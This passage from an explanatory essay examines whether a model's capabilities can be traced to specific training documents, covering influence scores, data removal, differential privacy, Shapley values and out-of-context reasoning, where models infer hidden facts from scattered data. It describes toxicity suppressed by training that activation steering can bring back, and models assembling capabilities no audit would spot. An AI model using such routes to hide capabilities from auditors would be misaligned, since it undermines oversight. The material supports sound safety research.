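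The content of the influential sequences also changed, from sharing words with the query in the smaller model to sharing its themes in the larger one, as in the shutdown example earlier. English sequences had considerably more influence on Korean and Turkish versions of a query in the larger models. A reader looking for shared words would therefore recognise fewer of the relevant documents as models grow. The figures describe older models, which date from 2023 or earlier and are small by current standards, but the trend with size gives no reason to expect newer models to depend more on single documents.

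### Facts and procedures

How widely the support is spread may depend on what the model has learned. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared factual questions with simple mathematical reasoning. They tested two Cohere language models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions on two-step sums, the slope of a line between two points, or linear equations. The researchers then scored 5 million documents of 512 tokens each for influence on the answers. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each score by the answer's information content, $-\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$.

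Individual documents usually had less influence on the reasoning answers than on the factual ones. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to have a similar influence on the answers to other slope questions with different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such correlation. Neither did most questions that only looked like the reasoning questions, so shared formatting explains only part of the pattern. The models seem to have learned a procedure from many documents and applied it to new numbers.

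The highly ranked documents for slope questions included a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line and a multiple-choice exercise on the slope formula. Such documents often explained the method but almost never contained the answer, whereas the top documents for factual questions often did. Pages from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, appeared near the top about ten times as often as their share of the corpus would predict. An auditor who found the JavaScript function would have no reason to worry about it, and removing it would probably change little because the corpus contains other explanations of slopes.

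However, influence was not spread more evenly for reasoning than for factual recall. In the 35-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked documents held a somewhat larger share of the positive influence for reasoning questions. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents. They also say the difference may be noise, since the top document was irrelevant for the reasoning question with the steepest distribution. There is better support for the finding that each document in the sample contributed little to the reasoning answers, whatever the shape of the distribution.

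Two features of the method could also have made the contributions look small. First, the sample might have missed a few rare documents that mattered a lot. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the sample contained many of the intermediate answers, such as 7 − 4 = 3, and the documents with those answers didn't rank highly. Second, the scores covered only the feed-forward layers and treated attention, which moves information between positions in the text, as fixed. Other researchers have found some kinds of reasoning in the attention layers, so some of the missing influence may be there.

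Later research supports the broad contrast. Matlin and colleagues cite a 2025 tracing study in which support for knowledge looked like memorisation and support for reasoning looked like generalisation. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trained models on procedural data, which are sequences generated by explicit algorithms, and found that certain kinds considerably improved particular reasoning abilities. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) gave models such data before ordinary training and found that it helped them learn language, code and mathematics. These sequences have no real-world subject matter, so a search of the training data for dangerous subjects would miss them.

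### Removing the highest-scoring documents

If a capability's support is spread across many documents, removing the ones ranked most influential should have little effect. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested this for toxic language in *IF-GUIDE*. They trained the small language model Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text. Its own toxic outputs were too rare and too alike to use as queries, so they used toxic passages from an existing benchmark and averaged their gradients. They then removed the highest-scoring training examples and retrained the model from scratch.

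Removing up to 10 per cent of the data, or about 100 million tokens, reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half the data reduced toxicity by 33 per cent, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, got 21 per cent worse. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage also fell by 13 per cent.

Either the support for toxic language was spread across many documents or the scores picked the wrong ones, and there is evidence for both. Coalson and colleagues also removed every example that a toxicity classifier scored above 0.25 and replaced the removed examples with clean text. To measure toxicity, they sampled 25 completions per prompt and averaged the score of the most toxic completion across prompts. On prompts that weren't toxic themselves, this average fell from 0.350 to 0.233, a drop of only about a third, even though they used the same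 classifier to select the examples and score the output. The remaining toxicity presumably came from text that the classifier rated as fairly clean.

But the document scores were also poor, because a document's score is a sum over its tokens. One abusive sentence in a long article adds little to the total, while shared function words can add a lot. Coalson and colleagues instead scored individual tokens and subtracted each token's influence on harmless passages, much as the developer might subtract the gradient of a nearly identical wrong answer. They selected tokens from documents with many high-scoring tokens, along with their immediate neighbours, up to 2 per cent of the corpus, and trained a new model with a penalty for predicting them. The new model's toxicity over all prompts was 0.101, compared with 0.557 for the ordinary model, and it lost only a little fluency.

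This result does not show that 2 per cent of the tokens had provided the support. The penalty trains the model to avoid those tokens, which is a much stronger intervention than removing them. Coalson and colleagues chose the penalty because they expected removal to fail as long as other toxic text remained in the corpus.

Another of their experiments suggests that the ability survived. In a billion-parameter version trained with the penalty, they looked for a direction in the activations that distinguished toxic prompts from harmless ones. Pushing the activations backwards along this direction raised the toxicity score to 1.0, the maximum. Such a push can badly distort a model's output, so the result is weak evidence about the model's normal behavior. But it is consistent with the model having learned to suppress toxic language without losing the ability to produce it.

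### A pattern in ordinary prose

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, given a few film reviews labelled positive or negative, a model can label the next one without any change to its parameters. Prompts like this are rare in ordinary text, so the text that teaches a model this ability is harder to recognise than toxic text.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, traced much of in-context learning to pairs of phrases that follow a similar template within the same stretch of text. One of their examples, a passage about infant mortality among refugees, contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "infant mortality in 2013". The first phrase helps a model predict that the second will end in a year.

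To find such pairs, they gave a copy of GPT-2 one small training step on the earlier phrase and measured how much better it then predicted the last token of the later one. If $c$ is the context of the later phrase, $x$ its last token, $w$ the original parameters and $w'$ the parameters after the step, the strength of the pair is

$$\alpha = \log p(x \mid c;\, w') - \log p(x \mid c;\, w)$$

For the strongest pairs, they replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one. They continued training four GPT-2 models on the altered text and tested them on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying a string. Their accuracy above chance was on average 51 per cent lower than that of models trained on clean text. Altering the same number of tokens at random reduced it by less than 2 per cent.

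The models could still learn the tasks. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, models trained on the two kinds of altered text scored almost the same. They had mainly lost the ability to work out the task from the prompt. Repeated phrases did not account for the whole effect. When Chen and colleagues left exact repetitions alone and altered only the other pairs, accuracy still fell by 38 per cent.

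No reader checking documents for dangerous content would flag the passage on infant mortality, and removing it alone would be pointless because similar pairs occur throughout ordinary prose. Chen and colleagues found the source because they had a hypothesis about a pattern and a way to alter that pattern across the whole training set. Ranking documents for a single prompt would probably not have led them to that hypothesis.

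The experiment probably overstates the effect of leaving the pairs out. GPT-2 had already learned from parallel structures, and the random tokens trained it to stop relying on them. Chen and colleagues say this is more aggressive than skipping the tokens, and they didn't train any model from scratch without the pairs. The largest model had 1.6 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in modern models.

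### A model in which no single sequence matters much

Influence scores are estimates, so they could miss important documents. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting how much any single training example can affect the model. In the usual method, the trainer computes a gradient for each example, shrinks it if it exceeds a fixed cap, sums the gradients in a batch and adds random noise.

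Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-parameter language model trained this way from the start. Each batch held about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the noise in any one direction had a standard deviation of about 0.6 times the cap. If every sequence in the batch pushed the parameters the same way by a hundred-thousandth of the cap, the pushes would add up to about 5 times the cap, well above the noise. Training like this limits what the model can learn from one sequence, but the model can still learn what very many sequences have in common.

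Let $M(D)$ be the model produced by training on data $D$, and let $D'$ be the same data with one sequence's contribution set to zero. Training is differentially private if, for every set of possible models $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D') \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D) \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. VaultGemma's guarantee has $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$.

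Now choose a test of some ability, and let $S$ be all the models that fail it. If training on the full data produces a failing model with probability $\beta$, training without any one sequence produces a failing model with probability at most

$$e^{2}\beta + \delta \approx 7.4\,\beta$$

Suppose that training fails to produce the ability in one run in a thousand. Whichever single sequence the developer removed, training would fail in at most about 7.4 runs in a thousand, so the ability would still appear in more than 99 per cent of runs. No single sequence is necessary for the ability, yet the model learned it from the data.

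The argument depends on reliable training. If training failed one time in five, the same formula would give a limit above 1, which rules nothing out. *VaultGemma* reports on only one finished model, so $\beta$ is unknown for any given test.

The finished VaultGemma model scored 51.8 per cent on ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option school science questions, well above the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing. Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without the guarantee, scored 71.3 per cent. On TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, VaultGemma scored 11.2 per cent and Gemma 3 1B scored 39.8. The relative loss is larger on TriviaQA, as expected if rare facts depend on fewer sequences than general knowledge does, though the two models also differ in other ways. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored the factual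 accuracy of text the models wrote on science topics and gave VaultGemma 39.5 per cent, against 50.4 for Gemma 3 1B.

Google's researchers also gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised passages, even allowing for small differences, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some. VaultGemma can still answer science questions, even though a developer looking for memorised text would have found none.

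Ordinary models have no such guarantee, and some of their knowledge may well depend on a handful of pages. VaultGemma's guarantee also weakens quickly when several sequences are removed together. For $k$ sequences, the factor $e^{2}$ becomes $e^{2k}$, and the term in $\delta$ grows but stays negligible for small $k$. With a failure rate of one in a thousand, the limit after removal rises to about 5.5 per cent for two sequences and 40 per cent for three. For four it exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer rules out losing the ability when they are removed.

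The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate one. Covering the removal of all seven copies of a document that fits in a single sequence would require a factor of $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million.

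## Does scoring groups of documents solve the problem?

If no single document stands out, the developer can combine the scores of many similar documents to see which kinds of text support the capability. Random errors partly cancel in an average, so a group can stand out even when none of its members does. Researchers have found real support this way, but they can't use it to show that a capability has no support. A document's contribution depends on which others are in the corpus, and adding up separate scores doesn't account for that.

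### Averaging by topic and format

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, scored groups of documents for OLMo 3 7B, an open model with a published corpus of 1.26 billion distinct documents. They used classifiers to sort most of the corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats. Each pairing of a topic with a format is a group, such as question-and-answer threads about social life, which makes 576 groups. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each group, 5.68 million in all, scored them with TrackStar and averaged the scores within each group. They did this for four multiple-choice tests: SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and the social science and STEM parts of the MMLU exam.

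The averages make some sense. Technical documentation was the top format for the science test and both parts of MMLU. Customer support was the top format for SocialIQA. Writing about literature and social life also scored above average on SocialIQA, but below average on the other three tests. The most extreme group for SocialIQA was customer-support pages about literature, with short, chatty questions and answers about book clubs. Its average was 16 standard deviations above that of a typical group.

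*How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), from Ai2, the institute that makes OLMo, proposes using such results to choose which data to enrich, reweight or remove, and then measuring what changes. That seems sensible, because a misleading result would waste only an experiment.

The averages are much weaker evidence that a kind of text contributes nothing. A group with low average influence per document can still have a large total influence if it contains many documents. The corpus holds about 34,000 customer-support pages on literature and 44 million pieces of academic writing on science and technology, so the academic writing could match the support pages' total influence with about a 1,300th of their average. Matlin and colleagues sampled the groups equally because a proportional sample would have left many small groups with too few documents to measure.

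They also expressed each average relative to the other groups, so some group always ranks first, just as some document does in a ranking. The sample left out arXiv, Wikipedia, and the corpus's dedicated code and mathematics collections, because the classifiers were designed for web pages. Two of the four tests are about science and mathematics, so the missing text may well have mattered.

Grouping also works only if the supporting documents are concentrated in some of the groups. In the earlier invented example, a million documents each had a true effect of 0.00001, and each score had an error of 0.001. Averaging 10,000 scores reduces the error to 0.00001, the same size as the effect, so even a group made up entirely of supporting documents would barely stand out. If the million documents were spread evenly over all 576 groups, every group would have the same true average, and none would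 stand out however many documents were sampled. The parallel phrases behind in-context learning may be spread that way.

### What the unlearning test confirmed

To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues made the model unlearn selected documents. Within each of the 24 topics, they compared unlearning the highest-scoring documents for a test with unlearning random documents from the same topic. (The description of the method specifies 2,000 documents, while the results refer to the top 200.) With three random seeds, this gave 72 comparisons per test. The study's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), reports how much more accuracy the model lost when it unlearned the high-scoring documents:

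| Test | Median extra loss (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social science | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

For SocialIQA, the high-scoring documents clearly mattered more than random ones. The evidence that they mattered more is weak for MMLU STEM and absent for MMLU social science. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage than unlearning the high-scoring ones.

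Matlin and colleagues call this "partial causal validation", and it leaves much untested. Both sets of documents in each comparison came from the same topic, so the test checks the ranking of documents within topics more than the ranking of the 576 groups. Unlearning is also a poor substitute for retraining, since Deeb and Roger found that a model can fail a test after unlearning and still hold most of the information. Finally, the comparison never isolates low-scoring documents to test whether the model could do without them, and a claim that a capability has no support in the data would need that test. The ARC-Challenge result gives little reason to assume the model could do without them.

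### When any one document is enough

Adding scores also fails when documents can replace one another, like the two copies of a page described earlier. Suppose instead that 1,000 pages explain the reaction, and that a model trained on any one of them can carry it out. If the ability counts as 1 when the model has it and 0 when it doesn't, every leave-one-out effect is zero, and so is their sum. But deleting all 1,000 takes the ability from 1 to 0.

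Retraining without a whole group solves this only if the group contains all the pages. If 999 are tutorials and the last is a forum thread, the developer can remove either every tutorial or every forum thread, and the model will keep the ability. After testing both, she might conclude that neither format supports the ability, although together they provide all of its support.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide the credit so that it doesn't disappear. Imagine adding documents to an empty training set one at a time in random order, training a new model after each addition, and crediting each document with the ability gained when it arrives. A document's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If $N$ is the full set of $n$ documents and $v(S)$ is the ability of a model trained on the set $S$, the value of document $i$ is

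$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

In the example, whichever of the 1,000 pages arrives first gets all the credit. Each page comes first in one in every 1,000 orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.001, and the values add up to 1. Shapley values always add up to the difference in ability between a model trained on all the data and one trained on none.

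Small Shapley values are still hard to interpret. A page would also get 0.001 if each of the 1,000 pages independently added a thousandth of the ability. In that case, deleting one page would slightly reduce the ability. The values also shrink as the number of sufficient pages grows, so a million such pages would get a millionth each. If models fail the test whatever their training data, every document gets a value of zero, so Shapley values can't show which documents support a capability that the test doesn't bring out.

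Computing Shapley values exactly would require training a model on every subset of the corpus. The developer could sample random orderings of the corpus instead, but any given page would receive credit in only about one ordering in 1,000.

### When extra documents add less and less

Real documents are rarely perfect substitutes, but something similar happens whenever each new document adds less than the one before. Suppose a model trained on $m$ relevant documents succeeds at a task with probability

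$$A(m) = 1 - e^{-0.01m}$$

The first document adds about 0.01 to the model's probability of success, and each later one adds about 1 per cent less than the one before. With 1,000 documents, the probability is 0.99995. A first-order influence score measures the slope of this probability at 1,000 documents, which is $0.01e^{-10}$, or about 0.00000045 per document.

| Documents removed | Loss predicted by adding scores | Actual loss |
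|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000045 | 0.00000046 |
| 500 | 0.00023 | 0.0067 |
| 900 | 0.00041 | 0.37 |
| 990 | 0.00045 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.00045 | 0.99995 |

The scores for all 1,000 documents add up to about 0.00045, but the effect of removing them all is almost 1, about 2,200 times as large. More accurate scores wouldn't help, because each one is already within 1 per cent of the true leave-one-out effect. The scores are tiny because the data contain far more support than the capability requires. The Shapley values would be about 0.001 each, since the documents are interchangeable and the full effect is divided equally among them.

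When the model has mastered a task, the developer can partly avoid this by measuring the log-odds, $\log\frac{A}{1-A}$, instead of the usual loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, and it flattens out as that probability approaches 1, while the log-odds keep rising. Here the log-odds are about 10 with all 1,000 documents, and each document adds about 0.01, which is no longer negligible next to the total. Log-odds don't help with the 1,000 interchangeable pages, because deleting one page leaves the ability the same on any scale.

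### How well do added scores predict real group effects?

Group scores may be more accurate on real data than in these examples. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regression models on five datasets and built 1,700 groups of training examples for each, ranging from 0.25 to 25 per cent of the data. To make the test hard, they built many of the groups from examples that shared features, clustered together or all had a strong influence on the same test case. They removed each group, retrained the model and compared the actual effect with the one influence functions had predicted.

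The predictions usually underestimated the effect, often by a lot, but they ranked the groups well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects. This is probably the best evidence for group scores, because in these models a group with a low predicted effect usually had little effect.

The result surprised Koh and colleagues, whose analysis shows that it need not hold in general. A group's predicted effect can be zero when a more accurate approximation gives a large one, and on synthetic data they constructed cases where the two estimates had opposite signs. The error can be especially large when few of the remaining examples constrain the model in the way the removed ones did, as in the last rows of the table above, where almost all the support is gone. They left open whether the good correlations extend to neural networks.

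*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies the harder task of finding the $k$ training examples whose joint removal has the largest effect. The usual method scores every example once and takes the top $k$. Hu and colleagues proved that this can fail even in linear regression with exact individual effects.

Duplicates show why. In linear regression, an example's leverage $h$ measures how strongly the model's prediction for that example depends on its own recorded value. If the data contain $c$ copies of an example, then

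$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one copy}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

If an example has ten copies, each with a leverage of 0.09, removing all ten changes the prediction 91 times as much as removing one, although adding the individual effects would suggest 10 times. A cluster of examples that look minor one at a time can therefore be the most influential group of its size. Effects can also cancel, so that removing either of two examples alone raises a prediction, but removing both raises it less than removing just one of them.

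The scores improve if the researcher removes the top example, retrains, rescores the rest and repeats. On a regression dataset about concrete, a simulated waveform dataset and handwritten digits, this adaptive method found sets with more influence than the one-pass method did, at every set size tried. But when the data contains clusters of copies, the first choice can be wrong, and the method can't undo it. With the 1,000 interchangeable pages, every score is zero, so there is no top example to remove first.

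*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports a similar failure in choosing which data to keep. The experiment used influence scores to select between 500 and 5,000 training images of digits or clothing, then trained a small neural network on each selection. Choosing the images with the best individual scores, without accounting for interactions between them, produced worse networks than choosing at random, because the selections left out whole classes of image.

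### Searching for the smallest set

Instead of adding up scores, a researcher can search for a group that matters and retrain without it. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this for image classifiers. They defined the data support of a test image $x$ as the smallest set of training images whose removal makes newly trained models misclassify $x$ on average. In symbols, with $T$ the full training set,

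$$\text{SUPPORT}(x) = \arg\min_{R \subset T} \bigl\{\, |R| \;:\; \mathbb{E}[f(x;\, T \setminus R)] < 0 \,\bigr\}$$

where $f$ is the margin, meaning the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class.

They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and trained 300,000 models, each on a random half of the photographs. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula, called a datamodel, that gives every training photograph a weight and predicts the margin based on which photographs a model was trained on.

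Because these models were each trained on a random half of the data, a datamodel can detect some redundancy that leave-one-out effects miss. Suppose either of two copies of a document is enough to give a model an ability. Each copy makes a difference only when the other is missing, which happens about half the time, so each gets a weight of about 0.5 instead of zero. With ten such copies, the weight falls to about 0.002, because the other nine must all be missing. With 1,000 copies, it is effectively zero.

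For each of 300 random test images, Ilyas and colleagues removed the 10 training photographs with the largest weights, trained several new models and measured the average margin. They repeated this with 20 photographs, then 40, and so on. From these results they estimated how many removals would bring the margin to zero, and added 20 per cent as a precaution. Retraining confirmed that removing this many photographs was enough for more than 90 per cent of the test images.

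For about half of the test images, the estimated set had 250 photographs or fewer. For 20 per cent, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Ilyas and colleagues also used other methods to guide the search, including influence functions and visual similarity as measured by a trained network. With the best of these, they estimated that more than 600 photographs had to be removed to make the model misclassify the same share of test images.

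A successful search gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest set of photographs whose removal changes a prediction. Whether the search finds a set of 600 or a set of 40, a smaller one may exist. Without the datamodels, someone could easily have taken the figure of 600 to mean that these predictions depended on hundreds of photographs. A failed search rules out only the sets it tried. If removing one set of 600 leaves a prediction unchanged, removing a different set of 20 may still change it.

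The better search also required training many models. Each CIFAR-10 model took seconds to train, and a machine with eight graphics processors could train 40,000 a day. Nobody can pretrain a large language model hundreds of thousands of times, so a developer would have to rely on guides that need less computation, and those did much worse in this experiment.

### Why nobody can rule out every smaller set

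To prove that no set of 40 photographs would change a prediction when removed, Ilyas and colleagues could in principle retrain the model without each possible set. There are about $10^{140}$ such sets. Even testing every pair, with only one model per pair, would take 1.25 billion training runs, or about 86 years at 40,000 runs a day.

A single retraining run without a million documents wouldn't rule out support for the capability from smaller sets among them, because the effects of different sets can cancel. It also wouldn't test sets that are partly outside the million.

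Statisticians face the same problem when they ask whether a study's conclusion depends on a few participants. Hu and colleagues describe a method by Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) that adds up influence scores to find a small set of observations whose removal might change a result. Researchers have applied it to published studies of microcredit. If the result changes when they drop the set and refit the regression, the conclusion is fragile. If the method finds no such set, the conclusion may still not be robust, because the method is not generally guaranteed to find the most influential set.

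A guarantee would require a lower bound, meaning a proof that no set below a certain size can change the result. Moitra and Rohatgi (2023) and Freund and Hopkins (2023) developed algorithms with provable guarantees for how many observations must be dropped to reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. According to Hu and colleagues, these work only in very specific settings, such as regressions with very few variables or only binary ones. A closely related regression problem is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method solves every case exactly.

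Linear regression is about the easiest case of this problem. A simple formula gives the exact effect of removing any set of training examples, so testing one set takes almost no time, and the only difficulty is the number of possible sets. A language model has at least as many possible sets, and testing a single one exactly takes a full training run.

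## How can harmless documents add up to a capability that none of them contains?

A capability is composed if it depends on several pieces of training data and none of them contains it. Even if the attribution tool puts exactly the right documents at the top of the developer's list, she may read them all without noticing anything wrong.

Suppose one web page says that a museum keeps its oldest clock in the east tower. A page on another site says that the east tower opens only on Sundays. A model that learns both facts and combines them can tell a visitor to come on a Sunday to see the clock, although neither page contains that advice.

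These two pages behave in the opposite way to the two copies described earlier, because the model needs both. Deleting either page takes the ability from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of 1. The effects add up to 2, even though removing both pages lowers the ability by only 1. Unlike diffuse support, this support comes from a few documents with large effects. An accurate tool should rank both pages highly, but a developer who opened them would find only facts about a museum.

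To see the problem, she would have to ask what the documents make possible together. Twenty documents form 190 pairs, which she could just about work through. The top 500 form about 125,000 pairs and about 255 billion groups of five.

Direct evidence can also be hard to notice, but a text search can find it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a few French words. A search for French words would have found those quotations. But the clock's opening day appears nowhere in the corpus, so a text search cannot find it.

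Yoon, Jun and No (2026) raise a similar problem in *Position* about deleting knowledge from a model. If a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, should it also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? A developer who wants to keep a fact out of her corpus has to consider every set of pages that implies it, at least if the model can draw the inference.

### Naming a city from its distances

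In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can draw such inferences during training. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as City 50337, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short exchanges about the distances and compass directions between the coded cities and known ones. To avoid giving the answer away, they used known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded one and added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance.

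No exchange identifies City 50337 as Paris, and each reveals only a little about where it is. If City 50337 is 11,800 kilometres from Santiago, give or take 200, it lies in a ring that covers about 3 per cent of the Earth's surface. A second distance narrows this to the places where two rings cross, and a third is usually enough to tell which crossing is right.

After this training, the models named the right city 56 per cent of the time, averaged over ten runs, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. The researchers also asked which of five dishes people commonly eat in the hidden city. The four wrong options were dishes from nearby countries. The models gave the right dish an average probability of 57 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the questions about cities.

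Another experiment required the model to combine far more examples. Each training example reported one flip of a biased coin, and the model had to learn whether the coin landed on one side 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Choosing correctly nine times in ten requires at least 122 flips. All the models preferred the answer "80 per cent", but those trained on the 80 per cent coin preferred it more strongly. Treutlein and colleagues could tell from the strength of this preference which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

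When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 named Istanbul instead, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. For this reason, the researchers chose famous cities for the main experiment, so the 56 per cent result is for favourable cases. The system prompt also told the model that the codes stood for real cities. In a third experiment, models learned simple arithmetic functions from their inputs and outputs and could usually write down a definition, but they struggled with more complicated functions. When applying one learned function to the output of another, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points.

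If the developer ran an attribution tool on the answer "Paris", it would presumably return some of the distances. She could work out the city from enough distances and a map, but only if she already suspected that the distances identified something. Removing a handful of exchanges would change little, because each city had 5,045 of them. A capability can therefore be both composed and diffuse.

Asking another model to read the documents together might not help either. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 training examples into GPT-3.5's prompt, and it did no better than the baseline on the city task. They did not let it write out its reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about what a newer model could find if it reasoned before answering.

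In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought models were unlikely to show this ability in contexts that matter for safety, which would require much more complex inferences. Later research has found other kinds of inference from training data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which language models trained to choose the risky option sometimes described themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reviews evidence that models also learn more from sources that other training data shows to be reliable. None of these experiments shows a model piecing together a dangerous procedure from ordinary pretraining data, a much harder task than learning from thousands of examples of the same kind.

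### Combining two facts learned separately

Research on two-hop questions gives a reason to doubt that models combine facts easily. A model may know that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, but still fail to say when Barack's wife was born. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) cites earlier work on this "compositionality gap", the proportion of cases in which a model knows the separate facts but can't combine them. The paper reports that the gap was considerable across different language models and did not shrink as the models got larger.

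*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a cleaner test with invented facts, which the models could not have seen in pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on these facts. All four models recalled the single facts perfectly. They answered new two-hop questions well when they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they could not.

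The models' loss was also about the same on correct answers as on random ones, which matters for the idea of writing an answer by hand and tracing it. A developer who put the correct answer directly after the question and measured its loss would have found no sign of an ability that the same model had when it reasoned in writing.

If $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $r$ the reasoning the model writes in between, the probability of reaching the answer is

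$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_r p(r \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, r)$$

If the developer's query puts the answer directly after the question, it tests only the case in which the reasoning $r$ is empty. To trace the capability, she has to include the reasoning in the query. An accurate attribution tool would then trace each step to the training examples for one of the facts, and she would again be reading harmless documents.

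Models may have failed the two-hop experiment because both facts were new to them. The models that identified the right food for a hidden city also had to make two connections, from the code to a country and from the country to a dish, but they learned only the first during fine-tuning. The second was common knowledge from pretraining. The weak result on applying one new function to another fits this explanation, though the experiments differ in too many ways to settle it.

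A corpus can therefore contain all the pieces of a capability without giving the model that capability. But the leading models now usually reason in writing before they answer, so a failure to combine facts without written reasoning offers little reassurance.

### How many combinations are there?

If models could combine their skills freely, no corpus could show an example of everything they can do. The number of ways to choose five skills from 1,000 is

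$$\binom{1000}{5} = \frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998 \times 997 \times 996}{120} \approx 8.25 \text{ trillion}$$

In 2023, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal proposed a theory of such combinations, which assumed that each piece of text draws on a few random skills. Under that assumption, a model that gets better at predicting text must also get better at using skills, both separately and together. The same year, they and several colleagues published Skill-Mix, a test that picks skills at random from a list and asks a model for a short text that uses all of them. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills. The researchers argued that its training data was unlikely to have included so many of the combinations, so GPT-4 must have produced some that it had not seen in training.

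One passage can illustrate many combinations, so the large number of combinations is less decisive than it looks. The corpus searched by Chang and colleagues has 365 million passages. If each passage showed five random skills, the corpus would cover about one combination in 22,600. But a passage that used 20 skills would contain 15,504 groups of five, and 365 million such passages would cover about half of all the combinations. Real text would cover fewer, because some skills often occur together and others almost never do. Two skills can also occur in the same passage without the writer combining them.

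The bigger assumption is that skills combine freely, and the two-hop results show that they don't always. A 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues suggests that combining skills is partly a skill itself. They fine-tuned smaller models on texts that used up to three skills, and the models got better at writing texts with four or five. The improvement extended to skills left out of the fine-tuning data. A model may therefore leave many combinations of its skills unused until later training teaches it to combine them.

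If only one combination in a thousand worked, about 8 billion would remain, far more than anyone could test. Most would be useless or harmless, and the count doesn't identify the dangerous ones. With so many possible combinations, the lack of an example in the corpus is weak evidence that a model can't do something, but the count doesn't show that the model can.

### Practising combinations through reinforcement learning

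In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The training data may consist only of problems and a way to check the answers, so no human has to write down how to combine the skills each problem requires.

In 2025, Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model can gain new abilities by combining ones it already has. They taught a language model some invented functions that alter strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one function to the output of another. The model learned to solve combinations it hadn't practised, including longer chains than any in the reinforcement learning problems. It could also transfer this ability to a different kind of task if it already knew the individual steps. Ordinary next-word training on the same problems did not have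 these effects.

Other researchers doubt that reinforcement learning adds much to what a model can already do. Earlier in 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when given many attempts. Rathi and Radford cite this work to support the view that later training mostly brings out capabilities from pretraining.

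The disagreement is partly about what counts as having a capability. Suppose a task has six steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will complete about 1.6 per cent of its attempts. A tester who tries once will probably conclude that it can't do the task, but one who tries 256 times has a 98 per cent chance of seeing it succeed. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate of each step to 95 per cent, the model will complete about 74 per cent of its attempts. One researcher could reasonably call this a new skill, while another could point out that the model could already do the task. Yuan and colleagues have the stronger case when a model also solves longer chains or different tasks, because becoming more reliable on the practice problems doesn't by itself explain that.

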